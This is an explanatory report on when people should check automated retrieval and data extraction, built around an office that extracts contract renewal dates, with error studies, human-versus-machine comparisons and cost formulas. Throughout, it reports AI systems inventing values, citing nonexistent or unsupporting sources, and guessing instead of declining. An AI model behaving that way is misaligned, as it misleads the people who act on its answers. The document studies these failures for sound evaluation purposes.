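# When Human Verification Remains Necessary in Automated Information Retrieval and Processing

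## What an automated answer passes through before someone uses it

Automated information retrieval uses computers to find documents relevant to a question. Automated processing turns the contents of those documents into something shorter or easier to use, such as a date, a row in a table or a summary with citations. Examples include web search, software that reads invoices, and research agents (programs that run many searches and then write a report). *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes how, until recently, office workers read filings, insurance claims and purchase orders and typed the values into a database. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, now do much of this work.

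Automated retrieval systems make mistakes, as did the people who did this work before them. An organisation that relies on such a system has to decide which answers, if any, a person should check before anyone acts on them. The steps that test an answer before that point, whether human or automatic, form a verification chain. Where a person is useful in that chain depends on what can go wrong as the system produces an answer.

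### An office with 10,000 contracts

An imaginary office holds 10,000 supplier contracts, most of which renew automatically unless the office gives notice in time. A machine reads each contract and enters a renewal date in a calendar. If it enters a date that is too late, the office misses the notice deadline and pays for another term it may not want.

Contracts often do not state their renewal dates. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, includes a clause under which an agreement will "automatically renew for consecutive periods of two (2) years each" after its first term. To calculate a renewal date, the reader needs the agreement's start date and the length of its first term.

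Suppose a contract started on 1 March 2021 with a first term of three years and two-year renewals after that. It renewed on 1 March 2024 and 1 March 2026, so in December 2026 the next renewal date is 1 March 2028. But if the parties signed an amendment in 2023 that cut the renewal periods to one year, the next renewal date is 1 March 2027. If the contract requires 60 days' notice, the office must give it by 31 December 2026. A machine without the amendment does the arithmetic correctly but gives a renewal date that is one year too late.

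### Finding and selecting documents

Many systems of this kind use a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into passages, a search step finds those closest to the question, a ranking step selects the best few, and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system and sorted its failures into 16 types according to the stage that caused them. Early errors tend to cause later ones because the model can only work with the passages it receives.

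Two measures describe how well a search worked. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the found documents that are relevant. Suppose 500 amendments in the office's archive change a renewal date, and a search for them returns 400 documents, including 300 of those amendments. Recall is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and precision is 300 out of 400, or 75%. A wider search usually raises recall and lowers precision.

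Minor wording choices can lower recall. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer used "the country" instead of the name, so the search rated it as irrelevant, and the model gave a vague answer from another passage. A search could likewise miss an amendment that refers only to "the Agreement" and doesn't name the supplier.

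Recall is worst when a question has many right answers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of programs that search for academic papers, the best of three found 41% of the right papers on average when there were 5 to 25 of them, and 28% when there were more than 150. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where the task is to find papers that could inspire new research, about half of the relevant papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The agents also discarded many relevant papers. Of those in the top 100 results of an ordinary search, one agent kept 57% among its own top results and another kept 48%. Papers that could inspire research are less clearly defined than amendments to a known contract, so the office can expect better recall than this, but it would have to measure how much better.

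When a document drops out at the ranking stage, the answer can show that information was missing. Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found the passage with one man's eight-year sentence, but the passage ranked too low to reach the model. The system answered that the other man's four-year sentence was longer, and added that the context did not mention the first man's sentence.

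Selection also means choosing between versions of a fact. An expired clause can match a question as closely as the current one. In a *NuggetIndex* (2026) test on Wikipedia facts that change over time, only 84% of the statements retrieved by one method, which splits text into single statements, were valid at the date in question. Giving the model all the versions may not solve the problem. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) cites work by Qiao and colleagues in which several updates of one fact in a text could bias models towards the earlier values.

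*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a constructed case similar to the office's own. An investment report comes with later amendments, and the value of one holding appears in four tables. According to a note on page 2, any amendment of the type "restatement" replaces all earlier tables. The correct value, 164,865, is on page 32. A system that misses the last restatement takes 181,170 from page 5 instead, and the same mistake can make 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong.

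### Extracting and summarising

A machine can have the right page and still misread it. The common failures that Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe for business documents include stopping before the end of a long list, picking the wrong mention of a fact, confusing similar dates, and inventing a value for a blank field. An invented value would hurt the office wherever a contract has no renewal clause and the right entry is "none".

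In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled, and scored each field by F1, an average of precision and recall that reaches 1 when a system finds everything and adds nothing wrong. No model scored above 0.67 on the renewal term, 0.84 on the end date or 0.89 on the effective date, but five of the six scored 1 on the notice period for renewal. The sample is small, the company behind the study was testing its own model, and the scoring did not convert dates to a common format, so some right answers may have counted as wrong. Even so, this uneven accuracy is awkward for the office, which needs most of these fields at once.

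Newer models also have trouble with hard documents. On the 100 documents of ExtractBench Pro, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 61 entirely right, although its average F1 on single values was 93%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 59 entirely right with an average of 96%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose documents that pilot systems had failed on, and their firm sells one of the tools in the comparison, so systems should do better on ordinary contracts. Even so, errors on single values add up across a document. If a machine read each of four values in a contract correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right in only about 89% of contracts.

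Sometimes the error is in the contract itself. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reproduces a lease with a five-year term starting on 1 January 2009. One sentence in the lease gives the end date as 31 December 2014, and another gives it as 31 December 2013. A five-year term would end on the 2013 date, but finding out whether the parties meant five years would require asking them or checking other documents.

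An automated answer with citations may cite a source that does not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents gave in answer to research questions. Most of these systems dated from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model, 5 to 18% of the addresses did not open. For 3 to 13% of all addresses, the page did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. This is strong evidence that the page never existed, but not proof, because the archive has gaps. The other dead links led to real pages that had since gone offline.

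A program can catch most dead links by trying them, but a real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations of 14 models against the linked pages. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. These figures are rough because another language model judged the citations, counting a claim as unsupported whenever the page left the matter uncertain, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. They also cover only models from spring 2026 or earlier.

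Later models still overstate their sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked current models whether anyone had already studied each one. In 43 cases a model presented an earlier paper as a near match, and in 34 of those the paper differed from the question in several key parts. Zyskind chose questions that were new, which gave the models many opportunities to make this error.

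The remedy for a failed answer depends on the stage at which it failed. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports that 32.5% of one system's failures came from retrieval and 31.0% from writing a flawed answer despite having the right evidence. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that a second search improved accuracy when the first had missed the expected passage, but made almost no difference when the system already had that passage and it lacked the needed fact.

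### Delivering the answer

The result then reaches a person or another program, usually without the material that produced it. A date in a calendar does not show the clause or amendment behind it, or any uncertainty in the calculation. Even a written answer can fail to state clearly what the model judged correctly. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a plain yes or no, it correctly classed 98% of the new questions as unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so clearly only 8% of the time.

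Some systems deliver each value with a pointer to its place in the document, which makes checking much quicker. The pointers are less reliable than the values. On ExtractBench Pro, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% for values alone and 72% when the correct location was also required. Systems tended to cite labels that appeared verbatim on the page and to omit the evidence for values they had calculated. A renewal date is often calculated, so the office's reviewer may have to work it out again from the contract.

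### Why a missing document is harder to check than a wrong date

A reviewer who doubts a date can check it against the contract, but has no reason to suspect a missing amendment when the contract, the clause and the date all agree. In the search for amendments described above, someone who reads all 400 results will discard the 100 that do not belong but will not learn that the search missed 200 others. If those 200 are among 50,000 documents outside the results, a reviewer pulling files from that set at random would open about 250 for each amendment found.

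Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed how badly careful people can misjudge the completeness of a search. Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit used keyword search on almost 40,000 documents. They insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant ones, and paralegals revised each search until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The lawyers saw only the documents the search returned, and most of those were relevant. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to sample documents that the search had not returned and have the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from.

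Search has improved greatly since then, but people with better results still can't reliably tell when they have found everything. Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be "Good Enough"?*, gave people ranked lists of varying quality and asked them to continue until they had found every part of an answer. People given nearly perfect lists stopped after finding 56% of the parts, on average. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, observed that research agents also stopped too early. An agent has to distinguish an item it has not found yet from one that does not exist. A claim by a person or an agent that a search is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is.

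### Where a person can stand

A person can check an answer before it goes out or after it is in use. The table shows the four usual points for this check as the office would encounter them.

| Position | What happens in the office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer before release | A reviewer compares all 10,000 dates with the contracts before any date enters the calendar | High cost, and reviewers miss errors |
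| Check selected answers before release | A reviewer sees only the dates that a rule picks out, for example those of contracts with amendments | The rule may let a wrong date through |
| Audit a sample | Dates go straight into the calendar; a reviewer later checks some at random | The audit estimates the error rate but corrects only the errors in the sample |
| Hear complaints afterwards | Nobody checks until a colleague or supplier objects | Many errors produce no complaint |

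A person who checks every answer can still miss errors. People tend to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants (automation bias), and they watch a machine less closely when it has usually been right (complacency). If people check only some answers, the errors they catch also depend on the rule for choosing which answers to check. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM on judging search results, describes a range from human judgment alone to full automation, including an arrangement in which a person is consulted only when two models disagree. Complaints are a poor way to find the office's most expensive error, because a supplier who receives another year's fee has no reason to object and the invoice looks like any other.

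An information oracle is a system that supplies a fact to a person or program that acts on it. The word is familiar from blockchains, where programs rely on oracles for facts about the outside world. An oracle is fully automatic if no person checks the fact before it is used. If the office's calendar program automatically sends termination notices using dates that nobody has checked, the machine that supplies those dates is a fully automatic oracle. This is true even if the office has a later audit or a complaints desk. Under selective checking, the machine is still a fully automatic oracle for every date that the office's rule lets through unchecked.

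### The order of decisions

The office should first test whether its machine makes more errors than its staff on these contracts, since the answer differs from task to task. Then it can work out whether a human check saves more than it costs, and whether a court or statute requires one regardless. If people will check some of the dates, the office needs a rule for choosing which ones, a realistic estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, and a way of working that raises that share. Next it has to measure the errors that remain and see which checks a second machine could do. With those results, it can weigh the gains and losses of letting dates through without human review, and decide where to keep a reviewer.

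## Testing whether the machine is less reliable than a person

Whether the office's machine is accurate enough depends on how accurately staff would do the same work. A machine that enters the wrong renewal date for 4% of 10,000 contracts puts 400 wrong dates in the calendar, which is still an improvement if staff get 5% wrong, but worse if they get only 1% wrong. Most published error rates for machines don't include a human error rate on the same items, so the office will probably have to measure both.

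### Setting up a fair comparison

The office should draw contracts at random from its archive and give the same ones to the machine and to the staff who would otherwise read them. Very easy items hide differences between the two. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a study in which a language model scored 100% at extracting data from papers on infectious diseases. The fields included the theme, the place and a short summary, which a reader could find in a paper's abstract, and none was a quantity such as an effect size. Items chosen because a machine failed on them, like the documents in ExtractBench Pro, make the machine look less reliable than it is.

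Nobody should tune the machine on the test contracts. If the supplier adjusts the machine's instructions until it gets every test contract right, the result is weak evidence of how it will perform on the rest of the archive. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that had tested language models on 440 tasks in medical research reviews. For 99.8% of the tasks, the studies did not report locking the test set before tuning the instructions. Some researchers may have done so without mentioning it, but a reader cannot tell.

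The staff and the machine need the same sources, and the staff need about as much time as they would have in practice. If a clerk can open the folder of amendments but the machine received only the original contracts, the clerk will do better because of the missing amendments, and the test will not show which is more reliable. The machine may also need more than one run, because its answers can vary. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable throughout, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

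Adjudicators then have to decide which dates are right. They should see the two dates for each contract in random order, with no sign of which came from the machine. They should also check a sample of the contracts on which the machine and the staff agree, since both may have missed the same amendment. Even a careful reference answer can be wrong. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes a test of a language model against labels from two trained evaluators, with an expert settling their disagreements. It reports that an audit corrected roughly a third of the labels examined for one criterion, data sharing, because the evaluators had disagreed about what counted. The office would have the same problem if one clerk took "renewal date" to mean the last day of the old term and another took it to mean the first day of the new one, so it should settle the definition before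 anyone reads a contract.

The office should also split the results by type of contract. Suppose one contract in ten has an amendment. The machine gets 2% of the plain contracts and 20% of the amended ones wrong, while the staff get 5% and 8% wrong. The overall error rate is 3.8% for the machine and 5.3% for the staff, so an office that looked only at the averages would give every contract to the machine. Giving the amended contracts to the staff instead would lower the combined rate to 2.6%. The office should also count late dates separately from early ones, because a late date can cost a year's fee, while an early one only causes a needless reminder.

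### How many contracts to test

A machine can make no errors on a small test and still make them in regular use. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 300 items, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a perfect score on 300 contracts still allows a true error rate of about 1% at 95% confidence, which for this office would mean 100 wrong dates. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so the office would need about 3,000 contracts without an error to bring it down to 0.1%.

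The same limit applies separately to each type of contract. If only 30 of the 300 contracts had amendments, a perfect score on those 30 would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10% on amended contracts. The office can reduce this uncertainty by including a higher proportion of amended contracts in the test than in the archive, then weighting the results by each type's share of the archive when it calculates the overall error rate.

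Comparing two error rates usually takes more items than checking that one rate is low. Suppose the machine's true error rate is 3% and the staff's is 5%. If each side read a different set of contracts, the office would need about 1,500 per side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same contracts for both can reduce this number considerably, because only the contracts that exactly one side gets wrong affect the comparison. If both sides get the same 2% of contracts wrong, the machine alone gets another 1% wrong and the staff alone get another 3% wrong, and about 800 contracts are enough.

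In a test of 1,000 such contracts, only the machine would be wrong on about 10 and only the staff on about 30. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests. The 20 contracts that both got wrong do not affect this calculation. The office would have had those errors even without the machine, and a clerk who redoes the machine's work would not remove them.

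### Ordinary people against a small language model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broader comparisons of this kind. The researchers took 1,886 questions from nine existing tests covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and the detection of deception. Each question received three to five answers from a pool of more than 420 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They set up their methods on 40% of the questions and reported results on the other 60%.

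| Test | Questions | Machine | Majority of people | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 180 | 98.3% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| FACTS Search (questions that need a search) | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 180 | 80.6% | 61.1% | 51.5% |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting sabotage) | 64 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 60 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 77.8% |

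The machine beat the participants' majority vote on eight of the nine tests. On the ninth, Hidden Agenda, people got 50 questions right and the machine 49, but a one-question difference is no evidence that people are better. A majority vote also overstates how reliable people are in most offices, where one person reads each contract. On FACTS Search, the test closest to ordinary retrieval, the average individual scored 28 points below the machine.

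Xu and colleagues also counted the items that the machine got wrong and people got right, since an average can hide such cases. These made up only 8.9% of items, excluding SimpleQA Verified, where the machine made almost no errors. The machine got about 31% of items wrong, so people had the right answer to somewhat under a third of the questions it missed. Anyone who knew in advance which questions those were could have used people's answers for them and raised accuracy from 68.9% to nearly 78%.

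In practice it was hard to tell which questions these were. The researchers tried several rules that used the human answer when the machine's confidence was low or the people's was high. The best rule reached 69.3%, or about four more right answers in 952, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The machine was about as confident when wrong as when right. On 122 questions from the group where it was least confident, unaided people scored 28.4% and the machine 37.7%. Showing people the machine's two most likely answers raised their score to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted right suggestions. On the questions the machine had got wrong, they improved only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

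These results are weak evidence about experts, because the participants were lay people and some of the questions called for specialist knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the human majority scored 44.3% against the machine's 68.2%, but a chemist answering the chemistry questions could do much better than that majority. Likewise, the office's contract manager may know which suppliers always amend their terms, which a recruited stranger would not. The machine tested, GPT-5-mini, is well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But its training data may have included some of these public questions, which would make its scores too high.

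### Lawyers and medical researchers

Lawyers began comparing people with machines on professional work long before language models. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and lawyers used to find them by reading everything. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams reread a sample of 5,000 documents from an earlier review. Each team picked out only about half the documents the first reviewers had marked as relevant. Two automated systems agreed with the first reviewers about as well as the teams did.

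Low agreement shows that at least some of the readers were wrong, but not which ones. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used data from a public evaluation in which a senior lawyer ruled on disputed documents. Across five topics, reviews that combined software with human judgment averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for people reading every document. In the assisted reviews, people read about 2% of the documents. Grossman and Cormack took the assisted-review results from two strong teams, one of them Cormack's own. People guided the software throughout, so the study does not show how it would have done alone.

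More recent evidence comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies that bear on a medical question. Reviewers screen thousands of search results for relevant studies, then extract data from the studies they keep. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that does both tasks with language models, and compares it with graduate-level researchers. In screening 32,357 search results, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant ones and the researchers kept 81.7%. Otto-SR rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones and the researchers rejected 98.1%. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about three of every 100 relevant studies and the researchers would miss about 18.

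For data extraction, otto-SR was right on 93.1% of values and the researchers on 79.7%. Adjudicators set the reference answers fairly, by comparing disputed values blind. The screening test was less even-handed because it took the original reviewers' final decisions as the truth, so a machine was marked wrong for keeping a relevant study that they had wrongly excluded. Reviewers can miss eligible studies, as became clear when otto-SR redid 12 reviews by Cochrane, a publisher of health research reviews. It found 114 eligible studies where the Cochrane reviewers had found 64, and two people reviewed every discrepancy.

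Cao, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026, calls this "superhuman performance". The machine outperformed the people in the test on these reviews, but that result depends on how good those people were. *Core open science practices* cites earlier research in which single reviewers got from 15% to over 40% of extracted data wrong. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, measured an error rate of 11% among people working on six ongoing reviews. A machine with a 13% error rate would look excellent compared with otto-SR's human researchers but slightly worse than Gartlehner's. The office therefore can't rely on a human error rate from someone else's study.

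Gartlehner and colleagues compared people working alone with people who checked drafts from a language model, using versions of Claude from 2024 or earlier. Across 9,341 pieces of data, the checked drafts were 91.0% correct and the human-only work was 89.0% correct. Serious error rates were similar, at 2.5% for the checked drafts and 2.7% for the human-only work, and the drafts saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results support using a machine for the first draft, but the study had no group in which the machine worked alone, so it cannot show whether the drafts needed checking.

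Cochrane's experience has been less encouraging. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, the organisation's editor-in-chief writes that current tools are "far from ready for mainstream adoption". At Cochrane, each review took longer with the tools than without them, partly because both the tool and its operator needed long training. The editor also objects that most tools are proprietary, so it is impossible to check whether one favours a particular drug company's trials. These objections concern time and independence more than accuracy, so they don't contradict the otto-SR figures, but they suggest that results reported by a system's developers may not hold in other people's workflows. Slides published by the National Academies describe a Cochrane study meant to settle this by comparing human-only, partly automated and fully automated methods within ongoing reviews.

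### Error rates of assistants and AI search

Audits of assistants in everyday use mostly measure the machine alone. They suggest what error rate to expect, but don't compare it with a person's.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest audits of AI answers about news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judge answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ASIS International reports that, of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with their sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% is the most useful figure to compare with human error rates, since an answer with a poor source can still be right. The EBU report found significant problems in 37% of answers to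 the BBC's own questions, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study. Because the assistants were already improving and the audit is now more than a year old, its figures are probably too high for current models.

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above many search results, have also improved. The Decoder reports that Oumi, an AI company, tested them for the New York Times with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google said the study had "serious holes". The 9% error rate in February is half the 18% that Xu and colleagues' participants got wrong on a related version of the same test, even by majority vote. The two tests used different questions and conditions, so this only suggests that the machine might do better in a direct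 comparison. However, the answers became harder to check, as the share of right answers that the linked pages did not confirm rose from 37% in October to 56% in February.

Election questions have given assistants more trouble, perhaps because the right answers depend on the place and change from year to year. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents an audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI services before the American midterms. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on these questions one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, so an average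 across services is a poor guide to the one an office has bought. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Other election tests gave worse results because they required more complete answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that counted omissions as well as outdated information, and found that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. They failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that looked as if AI had helped write them, and a voter searching the web could have found the same pages.

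*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test comparing chatbots with search engines, the usual alternative. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did. The AI summaries above search results also did worse than the chatbots. The test does not measure how often people using a search engine would have been fooled, because they still have to choose which results to believe.

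A model's error rate depends heavily on what it does when it does not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. The rate is the share of questions a model guessed at among those it could not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

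These percentages measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. With a hallucination rate of 59%, the first answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second, with a rate of 4%, answers one or two wrongly and declines the rest, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. The second model leaves more questions for the staff, but they know which ones. In its own test, the office should record refusals separately from errors, for clerks as well as for the machine.

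Errors that survive into finished work are rarer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for non-existent references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million scientific papers. They searched large databases for each cited title and measured the share with no match. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they subtracted the unmatched share from before language models became common, and used the remainder as their estimate of invented references. By August 2025 this estimate had reached 0.27% of references in a collection of published medical and life science papers, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

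These rates are far below those for models tested on their own. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from 19.9% to 91.4% for models from 2023 to 2025. Authors choose most of their references themselves and presumably remove some of the bad ones, so the rates for papers reflect both human and machine work. Later checks removed few of the rest. About 79% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not set out to check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and 85% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. Fabricated citations have also reached court filings.

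### Where people still do better

Little direct evidence shows people beating current machines at retrieval tasks. Xu and colleagues looked at individual questions in three of their tests to see where people succeeded and the machine failed. In FACTS Search, these tended to be simple questions that a single search could answer, while the machine did better on questions that took several steps. In the deception tests, people noticed social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the machine was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage within routine operations. On SHADE-Arena, where people spotted those signs of fraud, they still scored 16 points below the machine overall. People seem more useful there as an additional check than as a replacement for the machine.

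People probably still have an advantage on facts that changed recently or differ from place to place. Full Fact found that chatbots presented outdated information as current and gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The election audits found similar errors. None of these audits tested people on the same questions, and an ordinary person may do no better than a chatbot. A clerk in the local elections office would very likely do better because they work with the current rules every day, but a stranger hired to check the chatbot's answers would not have that advantage.

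A person is also more reliable when the documents do not contain the answer, as with the lease that gave two end dates. A person can call the landlord, while a machine that has only the lease can at best report the conflict. Some questions, such as whether a supplier's informal email counts as an amendment, have no right answer until the organisation chooses one. The office's lawyer can make that decision and take responsibility for it.

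Evidence from medical data extraction suggests that a good current system may well match or beat the office's staff on plain contracts that state their dates clearly. The office should check this with a few hundred contracts and spend most of the test on amended, contradictory and unusual ones, where the staff know things that are not in the files.

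## Working out whether a human check pays

Once the office has measured its machine's error rate, it can work out whether checking the dates would save more than it costs. Checking takes reviewers' time, and they sometimes change a right date to a wrong one. The more accurate the machine is, the more right dates there are for them to spoil.

### The break-even error rate

The calculation uses five quantities. The machine error rate *e* is the share of the machine's answers that are wrong before any check. The detection rate *d* is the share of those wrong answers that a reviewer finds and corrects, and the false-correction rate *f* is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of one check.

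For each answer checked, the reviewer removes *e* · *d* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) · *f*. The check pays if the net reduction is worth more than the check costs:

*e* · *d* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *L* > *c*

Solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate, above which the check pays:

*e* > (*c*/*L* + *f*) / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose the office's reviewers correct 70% of wrong dates and make 2% of correct ones wrong. A wrong date costs $200 on average and a check costs $2, so *c*/*L* is 0.01. The break-even error rate is then 0.03 divided by 0.72, or about 4.2%. The table shows the results at four error rates if reviewers check all 10,000 contracts.

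| Machine error rate | Wrong dates before the check | Missed by reviewers | Introduced by reviewers | Wrong dates after the check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 480 | $84,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 340 | $12,000 |
| 3% | 300 | 90 | 194 | 284 | −$16,800 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 228 | −$45,600 |

At a 10% error rate, the check removes more than half of the errors. At 1%, it more than doubles them, because the checker wrongly changes 2% of the 9,900 correct dates, which adds 198 errors. At that rate, the check would do harm even if it were free. Setting *c* to zero gives a break-even rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 2.8%. Between 2.8% and 4.2%, the check reduces errors but costs more than it saves.

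For a machine that is usually right, a small change in *f* has a large effect. If reviewers spoiled 1% of right dates instead of 2%, the break-even rate would fall from 4.2% to 2.8%. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% instead would lower it only to 3.3%. An office with an accurate machine may therefore gain more by making reviewers more reluctant to change a date than by asking them to look harder for errors.

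Factories have long used a simpler rule. In the version that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986, described on Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory inspects every item if the share of defective items exceeds *c*/*L*, and otherwise inspects none. This is the formula above with a perfect inspector, who finds every defect and never rejects a good item. For the office, Deming's threshold would be 1%. If the machine got 2% of dates wrong, the office would check everything under his rule, but its imperfect reviewers would increase the number of errors from 200 to 256.

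Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule that allows for imperfect reviewers. A check pays when the machine's error rate exceeds *r* + *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review. If reviewers ignore the machine's date and work it out afresh from the contract, *r* is their own error rate, so the office can decide by comparing staff directly with the machine. For example, if staff get 5% of dates wrong, redoing the machine's work pays only when the machine gets more than 6% wrong. But most reviewers look at the machine's date first, and their remaining errors depend partly on how many the machine made, so the office needs separate figures for *d* and *f*.

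The detection rate may also fall as the machine improves. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people verified an automated system's recommendations less often when it performed better. If the office's detection rate fell to 30%, the break-even error rate would rise to 9.4%, so a *d* measured on a poor machine will overstate the benefit of checking a better one.

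### When errors are very costly or hard to undo

A larger loss per error makes the cost of a check less important, but it doesn't reduce false corrections. If a wrong date cost $20,000 instead of $200, the break-even rate would fall from 4.2% to about 2.8%, and even larger losses would barely lower it further. If the machine got 1% of dates wrong, the same reviewers would still add more errors than they fixed, and each error would now be a hundred times as expensive. The office would need a better check, perhaps with a second person confirming every change. If that cut false corrections to 0.1% of right dates, the check would pay at any error rate above about 0.16%.

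So far, a reviewer's mistake has cost as much as a machine's. If the two differ, let *L*ₘ be the loss from a machine error that the reviewer could have corrected, and *L*ᵣ the loss from an error that the reviewer introduces. The break-even rate becomes:

*e* > (*c* + *f* · *L*ᵣ) / (*d* · *L*ₘ + *f* · *L*ᵣ)

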